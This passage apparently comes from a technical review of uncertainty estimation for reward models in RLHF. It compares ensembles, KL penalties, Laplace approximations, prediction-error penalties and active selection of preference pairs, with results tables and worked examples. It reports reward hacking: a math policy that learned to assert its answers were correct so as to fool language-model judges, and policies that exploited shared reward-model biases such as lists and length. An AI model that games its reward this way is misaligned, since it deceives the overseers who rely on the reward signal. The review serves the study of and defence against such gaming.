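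A KL penalty can also restrain a policy without an ensemble. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty prevented a policy from exploiting a single small judge with stray brackets and HTML tags.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report the clearest failure of a group of judges in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school math problems, and its reward was the probability that a language model judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90 percent. After much longer training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write empty phrases insisting that its answer was correct.

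Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the logarithms of the probabilities from four different judges. This average already penalizes disagreement. If three judges give an answer 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for an answer that all four rate at 0.5. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Showing a judge the correct answer for just 1 percent of the training problems largely prevented the collapse.

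## Why can a whole ensemble be wrong together, and would another method notice?

Reward models trained on human preferences can share errors, as Rentschler and Roberts's four judges did. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this by controlling how much of their training the ensemble members shared.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

They pretrained five models from T5, a family of Google language models, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in a random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text each model was trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A finetune ensemble consisted of five fine-tunings of one pretrained model, and a pretrain ensemble consisted of five models with separate pretraining.

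Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of a chat assistant's replies. In the third, the reward model judged whether a news summary was consistent with the article.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost interchangeable. At 3 billion parameters, they agreed with people on 71.4 percent of the Reddit comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. They differed much more on optimized responses. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary far higher than a random one. Other models also scored it above average, but by less. The table shows the other models' gain as a share of the choosing model's, and how often two models chose the same summary.

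| Parameters | Share of gain, same pretraining | Share of gain, different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 43% | 26% |

Models with the same pretraining shared most of each other's exaggerated scores, so a finetune ensemble gives too little warning of these errors. The table also shows that these models disagreed more as they got larger, at least up to 3 billion parameters, with larger models giving the same summary the higher score less often.

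### What separate pretraining gains

Eisenstein and colleagues then chose among 64 summaries by the ensembles' average reward. They used a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Parameters per member | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
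| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, an ensemble of separately pretrained models improved on a single model by at least twice as much as an ensemble whose members differed only in finetuning. But five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each only matched one model of 3 billion. At the largest size, rules that penalize disagreement between members did no better than averaging their scores.

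Reinforcement learning moves the policy further and exposes more errors. The next table gives the larger model's reward for the chat assistant after training against 220-million-parameter reward models.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble delayed overoptimization and made it milder, but did not prevent it. With 3-billion-parameter members, the ensembles' rewards kept rising over this range, but Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they replaced the T5 judge with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the members and probably shared some of their errors.

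### Flaws that the members rewarded together

To see what the policies were exploiting, Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy against a pretrain ensemble's average and others against its individual members, all with 770 million parameters. They found five flaws:

- The chat assistant turned its answers into lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training against the ensemble, the share was about 50 percent.
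- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it to contradict.

Policies trained against individual ensemble members drifted in the same directions, so averaging the members could not cancel their shared flaws. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because the paper reports the rise to 50 percent for only three of the five members.

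The preference data partly explain the longer summaries. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization pushed both far beyond anything in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The ensemble members must have associated lists with something else that people liked.

On the factual consistency task, ensembles helped only slightly, and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model learns the same simple strategy of writing very little.

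### Why more members would not help

An ensemble can average out only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose a reward model's error on a response is the sum of three independent parts: $b$, which every model shares, one part that depends on the pretraining seed, with variance $v_p$, and one that depends on the fine-tuning seed, with variance $v_f$. The expected squared errors of the average reward of $K$ members are

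$$\text{finetune ensemble: } b^2 + v_p + \frac{v_f}{K}, \qquad \text{pretrain ensemble: } b^2 + \frac{v_p + v_f}{K}.$$

With $b^2 = 1$, $v_p = 1$ and $v_f = 0.5$, a single model has an expected squared error of 2.5. Five members reduce it to 2.1 with shared pretraining and to 1.3 with separate pretraining. Adding more members cannot bring it below 1 in either case. Disagreement among the members estimates $v_f$ when pretraining is shared and $v_p + v_f$ when it is separate, but contains no information about $b$.

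The error that ensemble members share can be small on the training data and much larger elsewhere. Let $x$ be the length of a summary, and suppose every training summary has a length between 0 and 1. True quality is $x - x^2/4$, which rises up to a length of 2 and falls after that. Each member fits a straight line, and the slopes have mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.05.

| Length | True quality | Members' mean reward | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Error of the mean |
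|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 6 | −3 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 |

Disagreement increases with length, but the error increases much faster. At a length of 6, the error is 25 times the disagreement. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward of $0.70x$, which still favours the longest possible summary. Subtracting half the variance gives a reward that peaks at a length of 300. Moving the peak to the correct length of 2 requires a variance weight of 75, which a developer could find only by already knowing how quality depends on length.

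Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. Earlier work found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into the region where the members all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Would random prior functions help?

A Bayesian who allowed for curves would be very uncertain about summaries of length 6. The straight-line members are confident only because they cannot represent a curve. A randomized prior function can add one. In this example, each member gets a fixed random curve $c_k x^2$, where $c_k$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, and a straight line trained to correct it on lengths between 0 and 1. The best line cancels the curve's average slope over that range, which leaves $c_k(x^2 - x)$, apart from a constant. This remainder is tiny on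 the training data, but its standard deviation is 0.5 at length 2, 3 at length 4 and 7.5 at length 6. These values equal the errors in the table because the true curvature is exactly one standard deviation of the prior.

Random priors that are straight lines would not help here. The data determine the slope, so training would cancel almost all of the random slope at every length. The prior function has to vary in ways the training data do not determine.

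A prior function also needs an input that changes with the flaw, which a shared embedding may not provide. If the labels reward a flaw, as when people consistently prefer confident but wrong answers, training will override the random priors and teach the ensemble the same mistake. Prior functions could therefore expose wrong extrapolation, but not missing features or systematic errors in the labels.

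Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seeds, so their results do not show how well prior functions would work. They suspect that epistemic neural networks and dropout would share the problem, because neither measures distance from the training data.

### Does disagreement rise before quality falls?

An ensemble that underestimates its errors could still serve as an alarm. A developer could monitor the members' disagreement during reinforcement learning and stop training when it rises sharply. The alarm works only if it goes off before true quality has fallen far and stays silent while the policy is still improving.

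Disagreement among ensemble members tends to rise during policy training, as it did when Coste and colleagues optimized a policy against their ensemble's mean reward. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. But comparing rankings might not reveal a flaw that all the summaries share. If all five are twice as long as they should be, a bias toward length that the reward models share raises every score but hardly affects the order.

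A more direct test comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested LoRA ensembles.) They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 1,500 steps, without a KL penalty, on chat and on Reddit summaries. Every ten steps, they compared the learned reward with that of a 13-billion-parameter gold model and recorded several measures of uncertainty. Two were the disagreement of three 3-billion-parameter reward models and that of three 7-billion-parameter ones. Another used only the last layer of a single 7-billion-parameter reward model:

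$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the prompt and response, the sum runs over all the responses in the training data, and $b$ is now a constant that sets the scale. The formula resembles the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*, but its sum uses each response's embedding instead of the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. The uncertainty is large when $e$ points in a direction that few training embeddings share.

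The last-layer uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward grew. Disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models followed this gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Using five of these models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models learned the preferences less well. That is plausible, and it means the comparison between the ensemble and the last-layer method is partly a comparison between reward models of different sizes.

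They also tested a Gaussian process, which becomes uncertain about any input far from all its training examples. It gave a clear false alarm on summaries, where its uncertainty rose substantially between steps 100 and 500 while the learned and gold rewards were still close. They built it from a random sample of 2,000 training examples, so its uncertainty may have been high for some text only because the sample didn't include similar examples.

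These results show that uncertainty and error often rise together, but that is not enough to make uncertainty a useful alarm. Both tend to grow as training continues, so a count of training steps would also correlate with the error. Zhang and colleagues do not set an uncertainty threshold in advance or report how many steps of warning it would give and how often it would miss a decline or give a false alarm. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report these figures either. To estimate them, researchers would need to fix the threshold on some training runs and test it on others, including runs in which quality never falls.

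### Optimizing against the worst plausible head

Zhang and colleagues also use the last-layer uncertainty to change what the policy optimizes. They imagine an adversary who may choose any weights $\phi$ for the linear head that are close enough to the trained weights $\hat\phi$, where the allowed distance is smaller in directions with more training data. The policy then maximizes its advantage over a set of reference responses under the worst such head. If $g$ is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses, the adversary's best choice gives

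$$\min_\phi\; g^\top \phi = g^\top \hat\phi - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

The usual KL penalty is then subtracted as well.

A joint penalty is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, because the adversary has to use one head for all the responses. Suppose that half of the policy's responses differ from the references in one direction and half in the opposite direction, each with an uncertainty of 1. Separate penalties would average 1, but the joint penalty is 0, because any change to the head that lowers the rewards of one half raises those of the other. If every response drifts in the same direction, the joint penalty is also 1. The method therefore mainly penalizes systematic drift, such as when a policy turns every answer into a list.

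For the main comparison, they trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 chat prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Method | Opponent | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
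| Last-layer uncertainty, separate penalties | Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | +8.5 | +38 |
| Adversarial method | The same ensemble | +12.5 | +57 |
| Adversarial method | Five LoRA adapters | +46.5 | +68 |
| Adversarial method | Ordinary PPO | +11 | +57 |
| Adversarial method | PPO with reference responses | +10 | +16 |

The results favour the last-layer method, but they do not isolate the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The members of the 3-billion-parameter ensemble were less than half the size of the competing reward model, and the policy comparison did not include an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models. The reference responses also made a large difference. On summaries, the adversarial method led ordinary PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also used the references. With 100 posts, that 16-point lead has a standard error of nearly 10 points and could be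 chance.

The method is also limited by the embedding. Its theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the error by $U$ plus a constant, which Zhang and colleagues drop because it does not affect comparisons between responses. But the constant is only an upper limit on the error from the layers beneath the head, and the actual error from those layers can still vary between responses.

The formula scales distance by how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose they vary a lot with length, so that $M$ is 10,000 in that direction, but never vary in another direction, where $M$ is 1. With $b = 1$, a summary that is 6 units long has an uncertainty of 0.06, while a move of only 0.1 in the unused direction gives 0.1. The uncertainty therefore rises quickly for new kinds of features but hardly at all when the policy exaggerates a familiar one. The doubled length of the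 summaries in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues was an exaggeration of this kind.

### A Laplace approximation over LoRA weights

The last-layer formula includes uncertainty only in the head. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extend it into the backbone. They train one reward model with a LoRA adapter in the usual way, then apply a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. If $\nabla r$ is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to those weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the approximate posterior, the variance of the reward is

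$$\Lambda(x,y) = \nabla r^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla r.$$

The variance is large if the reward depends on combinations of weights that the training comparisons barely constrained. Two responses with the same final embedding can still have different gradients in the earlier layers, so this method avoids one limit of a Bayesian head. But it describes only small changes around one trained model, so it leaves out distant solutions, such as those that other pretraining seeds would lead to.

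The test resembled the one by Coste and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting by the ordinary reward eventually lowered the gold reward. Subtracting a multiple of $\Lambda$ or its square root from the reward gave considerably better results, and $\Lambda$ perhaps worked slightly better than its square root. Yang and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate the gains.

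In their comparison with ensembles, an ordinary ensemble clearly beat the single reward model, and applying the Laplace approximation to every member improved the ensemble further. This does not show that one Laplace model can replace several members. Their conclusion also mentions gains in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

The combined penalty also has a weakness, because Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent. Under that assumption, if five members each have a Laplace variance of 1, their average reward has a variance of 0.2. But averaging does not reduce errors that the members share. The formula also leaves out the differences between the members' rewards, which an ordinary ensemble uses to measure uncertainty.

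### Heads that output a distribution

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains reward models on numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each quality, the head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and training maximizes the probability they assign to the actual ratings. Ratings can determine both numbers, which is not possible with comparisons alone.

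Three such models, each with 8 billion parameters, form an ensemble. The largest gap between two members' rewards is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, and the largest variance that any member outputs is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty.

Lou and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs by using multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 233 × 6,124. Both measures were much higher on these than on examples from the training set. But the paper lists only three problems and three training examples, and a bare multiplication problem looks nothing like a conversation. All three listed answers are correct, so the high uncertainty identified unfamiliar text rather than bad answers. A more useful test would include fluent answers from a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model.

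In a second test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues rejected the responses with the highest uncertainty, and the reward models were more accurate on the rest. This supports using the ensemble to decide which scores to trust, but they did not compare it with a plain ensemble, which might do equally well.

The policy experiments filtered responses by the variance that a single model outputs, so their results don't measure disagreement between models. One experiment trained a policy with direct preference optimization on its own responses, ranked by the reward model. Using every ranked pair made the policy worse, but keeping only the half with the lowest variance made it better than a policy trained with a reward model designed for it. In the other experiment, a policy trained with PPO beat its starting model on 60.2 percent of prompts. Penalizing responses with high variance raised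 the win rate significantly, but a very strict variance limit left too few acceptable responses to learn from.

### Prediction error as a penalty

A final approach measures familiarity without estimating the uncertainty of the reward at all. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the activations in an intermediate layer of the reward model. They train it only on ordinary responses from the policy. On similar text, its predictions are accurate. On unusual text, they should be worse, so the squared prediction error can serve as a penalty in best-of-n:

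$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the vector of activations and $P$ the prediction. The idea reverses a method from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching states where its predictions are poor.

They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers per problem. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy at 512.

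| Problems | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty almost eliminated overoptimization on GSM8K. On the harder sets, though, the best strategy was to ignore the reward and choose the most typical answer. So part of the benefit comes from relying less on a poor reward model, rather than from identifying which of its scores are wrong. Some of it may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and wordy, and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first.

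Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations. With a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy at 512 answers was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the original method and 71.2 percent for the reward alone. This is indirect evidence about random prior functions, which also rely on a random network to vary on unfamiliar text. A random network's output may vary mostly in ways that have little to do with quality. But a prior function changes the ensemble members' rewards instead of measuring prediction error, so it could perform differently.

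Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on ordinary responses, but led to slightly lower accuracy at 512 answers. They also predicted the activations well on unusual text, which made that text harder to detect. Yu and colleagues did not include an ensemble in their main experiments. They argue that training several reward models is too expensive, and their method needs only one.

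They also prove that the penalty works in a simple case, under a strong assumption. Responses are Gaussian vectors, and the learned reward is exactly right in every direction the training data cover, so all its errors lie in other directions. Ordinary best-of-n then loses a fixed fraction of the achievable quality, however many responses it samples. That fraction is half if the errors contribute three times as much variance to the learned reward as true quality does. With a suitable penalty, the loss stays below a constant while the achievable quality keeps growing, so the fraction lost shrinks to zero.

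The length example violates this assumption because the training data cover length, and the error comes from extending the trend too far. In the linear version of the proof, the predictor matches its target perfectly at any distance along every direction the data cover, so its error would be zero even on a summary six times too long. Real predictors are not linear and might have a nonzero error on such a summary, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

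## Does disagreement help choose which responses people should compare?

Penalizing disagreement is meant to get better results from a reward model that will get no more data. A developer who is still paying for labels can instead ask people to compare the responses on which the ensemble members disagree. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from this with existing pairs of summaries, but later experiments with newly written responses have mostly had better results.

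### What one label can teach

Suppose an ensemble has four members and the developer can collect only one more label. All four members output 0.5 for the two birthday greetings, so the variance is 0. They output 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for the two proofs, so the variance is 0.16.

Bayes' rule shows why only the proofs are worth labeling. Suppose each member starts with a weight of 25 percent. If a person prefers the first proof, Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability it gave that outcome, then rescales the weights to total 100 percent. The two members that output 0.9 rise from a combined 50 percent to 90 percent, and the other two fall to 10 percent. Every member gave the same probability for the greetings, so a label on them would leave the weights unchanged.

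According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule is to pick the comparison with the highest variance across an ensemble. Other rules can also be sensible, because some uncertainty doesn't matter.

### Three rules for picking a pair

Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and picks the response that member scores highest. A comparison needs two responses, so double Thompson sampling draws two members and takes the response each scores highest, redrawing if the two responses are the same. Each response is therefore selected with roughly the probability that the ensemble assigns to it being the best.

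The table gives four members' rewards for four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| D | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |

Maximum-variance selection picks C and D, because the members' probabilities that C is better than D are 0.9 or 0.1, with a variance of 0.16. For A and B, they are 0.73 or 0.27, with a variance of 0.05. But all four members score C and D far below the other two, so the label would only show which of two poor responses is worse. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, because every member scores one of them highest.

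A mixed rule picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the response whose probability of beating it varies most across the ensemble members. If the first response is A, the rule pairs it with B, because the members all agree that A beats C and D.

### The first large gain

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing pairs. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the method under test picked two of them:

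- Passive sampling took two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and favoured responses with high rewards.
- Infomax, their name for maximum-variance selection, used the ten heads described earlier.
- Double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ensemble.

A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for human judges. It was trained on real human comparisons and agreed with about 75 percent of held-out ones. For each pair of responses, it computed a preference probability and sampled a label from it, so its labels were noisy, as people's are. After every 32 labels, the researchers retrained the reward model they were testing. To measure progress, they used that model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated judge compared the chosen responses with ordinary Gemini Nano responses.

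Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what passive sampling achieved with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell well behind. The researchers attribute this to Infomax choosing comparisons for information that does not help to find good responses, such as the order of C and D.

Double Thompson sampling clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best of the tested methods that had no uncertainty estimate. The ensemble predicted individual comparisons about as accurately as a single head, so the advantage probably came from the pairs that double Thompson sampling chose, not from a better reward model. The researchers illustrate this with one prompt for which the simulated judge preferred one response 57.5 percent of the time. Both methods had the order wrong at some point. The ensemble's confidence interval still included the right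 order, so double Thompson sampling kept testing it and recovered, while Boltzmann exploration did not.

### Training the policy at the same time

That experiment kept Gemini Nano fixed. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead updated the policy after each batch of labels, so later comparisons used better responses. They put 20 heads on a frozen backbone with 0.4 billion weights and trained policies with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion weights supplied the labels.

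With the mixed rule, their method needed between a half and a fifth as many human labels as the same online training on random pairs. It also trained the policy on extra pairs labelled by the ensemble, which required no human labels. In an experiment that separated these two changes, choosing pairs actively helped by itself and adding the ensemble-labelled pairs helped further, so selection accounts for only part of the reduction in human labels.

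Liu and colleagues point out that the right rule depends on who sees the responses. A chatbot that asks its users to compare two answers should make both answers good. A developer who pays labellers can show them bad answers, provided that the final policy improves. The researchers compared the three rules by both standards, using the smallest policy:

| Rule | Quality of the responses shown | Quality of the final policy |
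|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| Maximum variance | Worst | Middle |
| Mixed rule | Middle | Best |

The last column seems to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found that double Thompson sampling led to better final responses than maximum variance. The results may differ because the labels were used differently. In the Gemini experiment, the labels were used only to train a reward model, which then had to identify the best of 100 responses. Here the labels were also used to train the policy directly, by raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy learns little from this kind of training when the two responses are equally good.

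The labels from their reward model were deterministic, so they repeated the main comparison with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results were noisier, but the method still performed better.

### When uncertain examples repeat each other

Experiments with simulated judges don't show whether selection helps with real people's labels. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same human comparisons of summaries as Gleave and Irving. Their ensemble consisted of small networks on a frozen language model. They ranked the unlabelled pairs by disagreement, measured as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions.

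On Reddit posts, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, even with backbones of 70 billion and 140 billion weights. The rule kept choosing pairs that gave the ensemble the same information. Only about 70 percent of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

The four-member example shows how this happens. Suppose ten pairs of proofs all depend on the same question, so that the members output 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for each pair. After one label, the members' weights are 90 and 10 percent, and the variance for the other nine pairs drops from 0.16 to

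$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.9-0.1)^2 = 0.058.$$

A second label is much less useful than the first. But a rule that selects a whole batch before any labels come back still assigns 0.16 to all ten pairs, and may request labels for all of them.

Melo and colleagues corrected this by adding a second term to the score:

$$U(x,y,y') + \beta\, H(X \cup \{x\}).$$

Here $U$ is the disagreement, $X$ is the set of prompts already chosen, and $H$ estimates the entropy of their embeddings from the distances between neighbours. The estimate rises when a new prompt lies in a sparse region, and the program updates it after every choice within a batch. The constant $\beta$ now sets the balance between the two terms.

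The combined rule needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68 percent fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool. The saving on Reddit posts stayed between 31 and 33 percent with the larger backbones. Plain disagreement also beat random selection on the news articles at first, but the combined rule overtook it with more data. Removing either term made the results worse, so adding the ensemble's disagreement improved on variety alone. These figures measure how well the reward model predicted people's choices, and the researchers did not train a policy with it.

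Redundancy may also explain part of the gap between this experiment and those with more favourable results. Gleave and Irving, like Melo and colleagues, chose among pairs from many prompts, so pairs on one topic the ensemble was uncertain about could fill a batch. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew their prompts at random and used disagreement only to choose two responses to each, so the prompts stayed varied regardless of where the ensemble disagreed.

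### A hundred members on a 9-billion-weight model

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-weight Gemma model on 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, coding, mathematics and summarization. Several of them also worked on the Gemini Nano experiment.

The policy and the reward model start from the same Gemma model. The reward model has an ordinary head, which gives the point estimate, and an ensemble of 100 members. Each member combines two small networks that take the backbone's embedding as input. One is a fixed randomized prior function with two hidden layers of 256 units. The other, called a differential network, has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and is trained on the labels. Together, the added networks increase the number of weights by well under 5 percent.

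Training repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the 100 members give preference probabilities for all 120 possible pairs, and the pair with the highest variance goes to the judge.
3. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, computes a preference probability and draws the label from it.
4. The labels update the backbone and the ordinary head. They then update each differential network separately, with the backbone frozen.
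5. The reward model's predictions update the policy, using these prompts and another 64 that have no labels.

The last step changes the probability of a response $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

so the policy becomes more likely to write responses that the reward model prefers to the alternative. The small positive constant $\epsilon$, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, prevents a collapse that otherwise ends online training early. A further term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights. Disagreement influences only which pairs receive labels. It does not enter the policy's reward as a penalty.

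With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a conventional policy trained on 200,000.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

The tenfold saving combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues tested four algorithms, which makes it possible to separate some of them:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Random |
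| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The latest policy, updated after every 64 labels | Random pair out of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The latest policy, updated after every 64 labels | Highest-variance pair out of 16 responses |

Both periodic and online training did much better than offline training, although neither used an uncertainty estimate. The online algorithm already includes the affirmative nudge and learns from responses written by an improving policy. Choosing the pair with the highest variance then gave another large improvement. The tenfold figure compares the last row of the table with the first, so only part of that gain comes from using uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves but don't give a multiple for the gain from online to information-directed training.

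That step still isolates the effect of selection fairly well. The information-directed algorithm also replaces the usual linear head with a larger one, but the researchers found that this change did not help the other algorithms.

The comparison does not show why the selected pairs were better. The paper includes no version without the prior networks or with fewer members, and it doesn't measure whether members disagree more when their predictions are less accurate. A good result with prior networks is encouraging, given the theory behind them, but random starting weights alone might have produced enough disagreement.

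Another, simpler possible explanation is that, at least early in training, the method works by avoiding pairs of responses that mean the same thing. The researchers illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." They computed these variances before any training, so the disagreement came entirely from random networks applied to the backbone's embeddings. Such networks mostly disagree about responses whose embeddings are far apart. Comparing the method with a rule that picks the two responses with the most distant embeddings, which requires no ensemble, would test this explanation.

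### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. To obtain this figure, they fitted the win rate against the starting policy with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and each algorithm has its own constants $a$ and $b$. The win rate is 0.5 at $n=a$ and approaches 1 as labels accumulate. Two algorithms reach the same win rate when $(n_1/a_1)^{b_1} = (n_2/a_2)^{b_2}$, so the saving $n_2/n_1$ grows in proportion to $n_1^{\,b_1/b_2-1}$.

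A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that $b_1/b_2$ is about 2.2. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If the saving at 20,000 labels stays at 10, a ratio of 1.8 gives a saving of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.6 gives about 5,200.

The thousandfold saving also depends on the offline curve holding up to 1 billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment. Both curves assume that a 9-billion-weight policy could eventually win every comparison with its starting point. In the Gemini Nano experiment, every method's win rate appeared to level off instead. Unlike the measured tenfold saving, the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

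### One judge for training and testing

The Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model supplied the training labels and also scored the final policies on 1,000 new prompts. If it overrates some kind of response, such as answers in lists, a policy can raise its measured win rate by writing more of them. This applies to all four algorithms, so the test does not obviously favour one of them. But an algorithm that needs fewer labels to learn the reward model's preferences will also need fewer to learn that model's mistakes, so part of the saving in labels could disappear if people scored the policies.

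The simulated choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes, whereas real people can have preferences that no single reward explains. However, the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-weight model and learned from human data, so its choices are not trivial to predict. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement can speed up learning of a complicated reward, but weaker evidence about how many hours of human labelling the method would save.

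### Tests in which uncertainty did not help

Other experiments suggest that the most uncertain pair is not always the best training example. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone to choose one pair for each prompt. A language model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a separate reward model and policy on each finished data set. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers consider differences of at least 0.008 between policies, or 0.02 between reward models, to be significant.

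| Rule | Pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | Widest bounds on the preference probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two posterior draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
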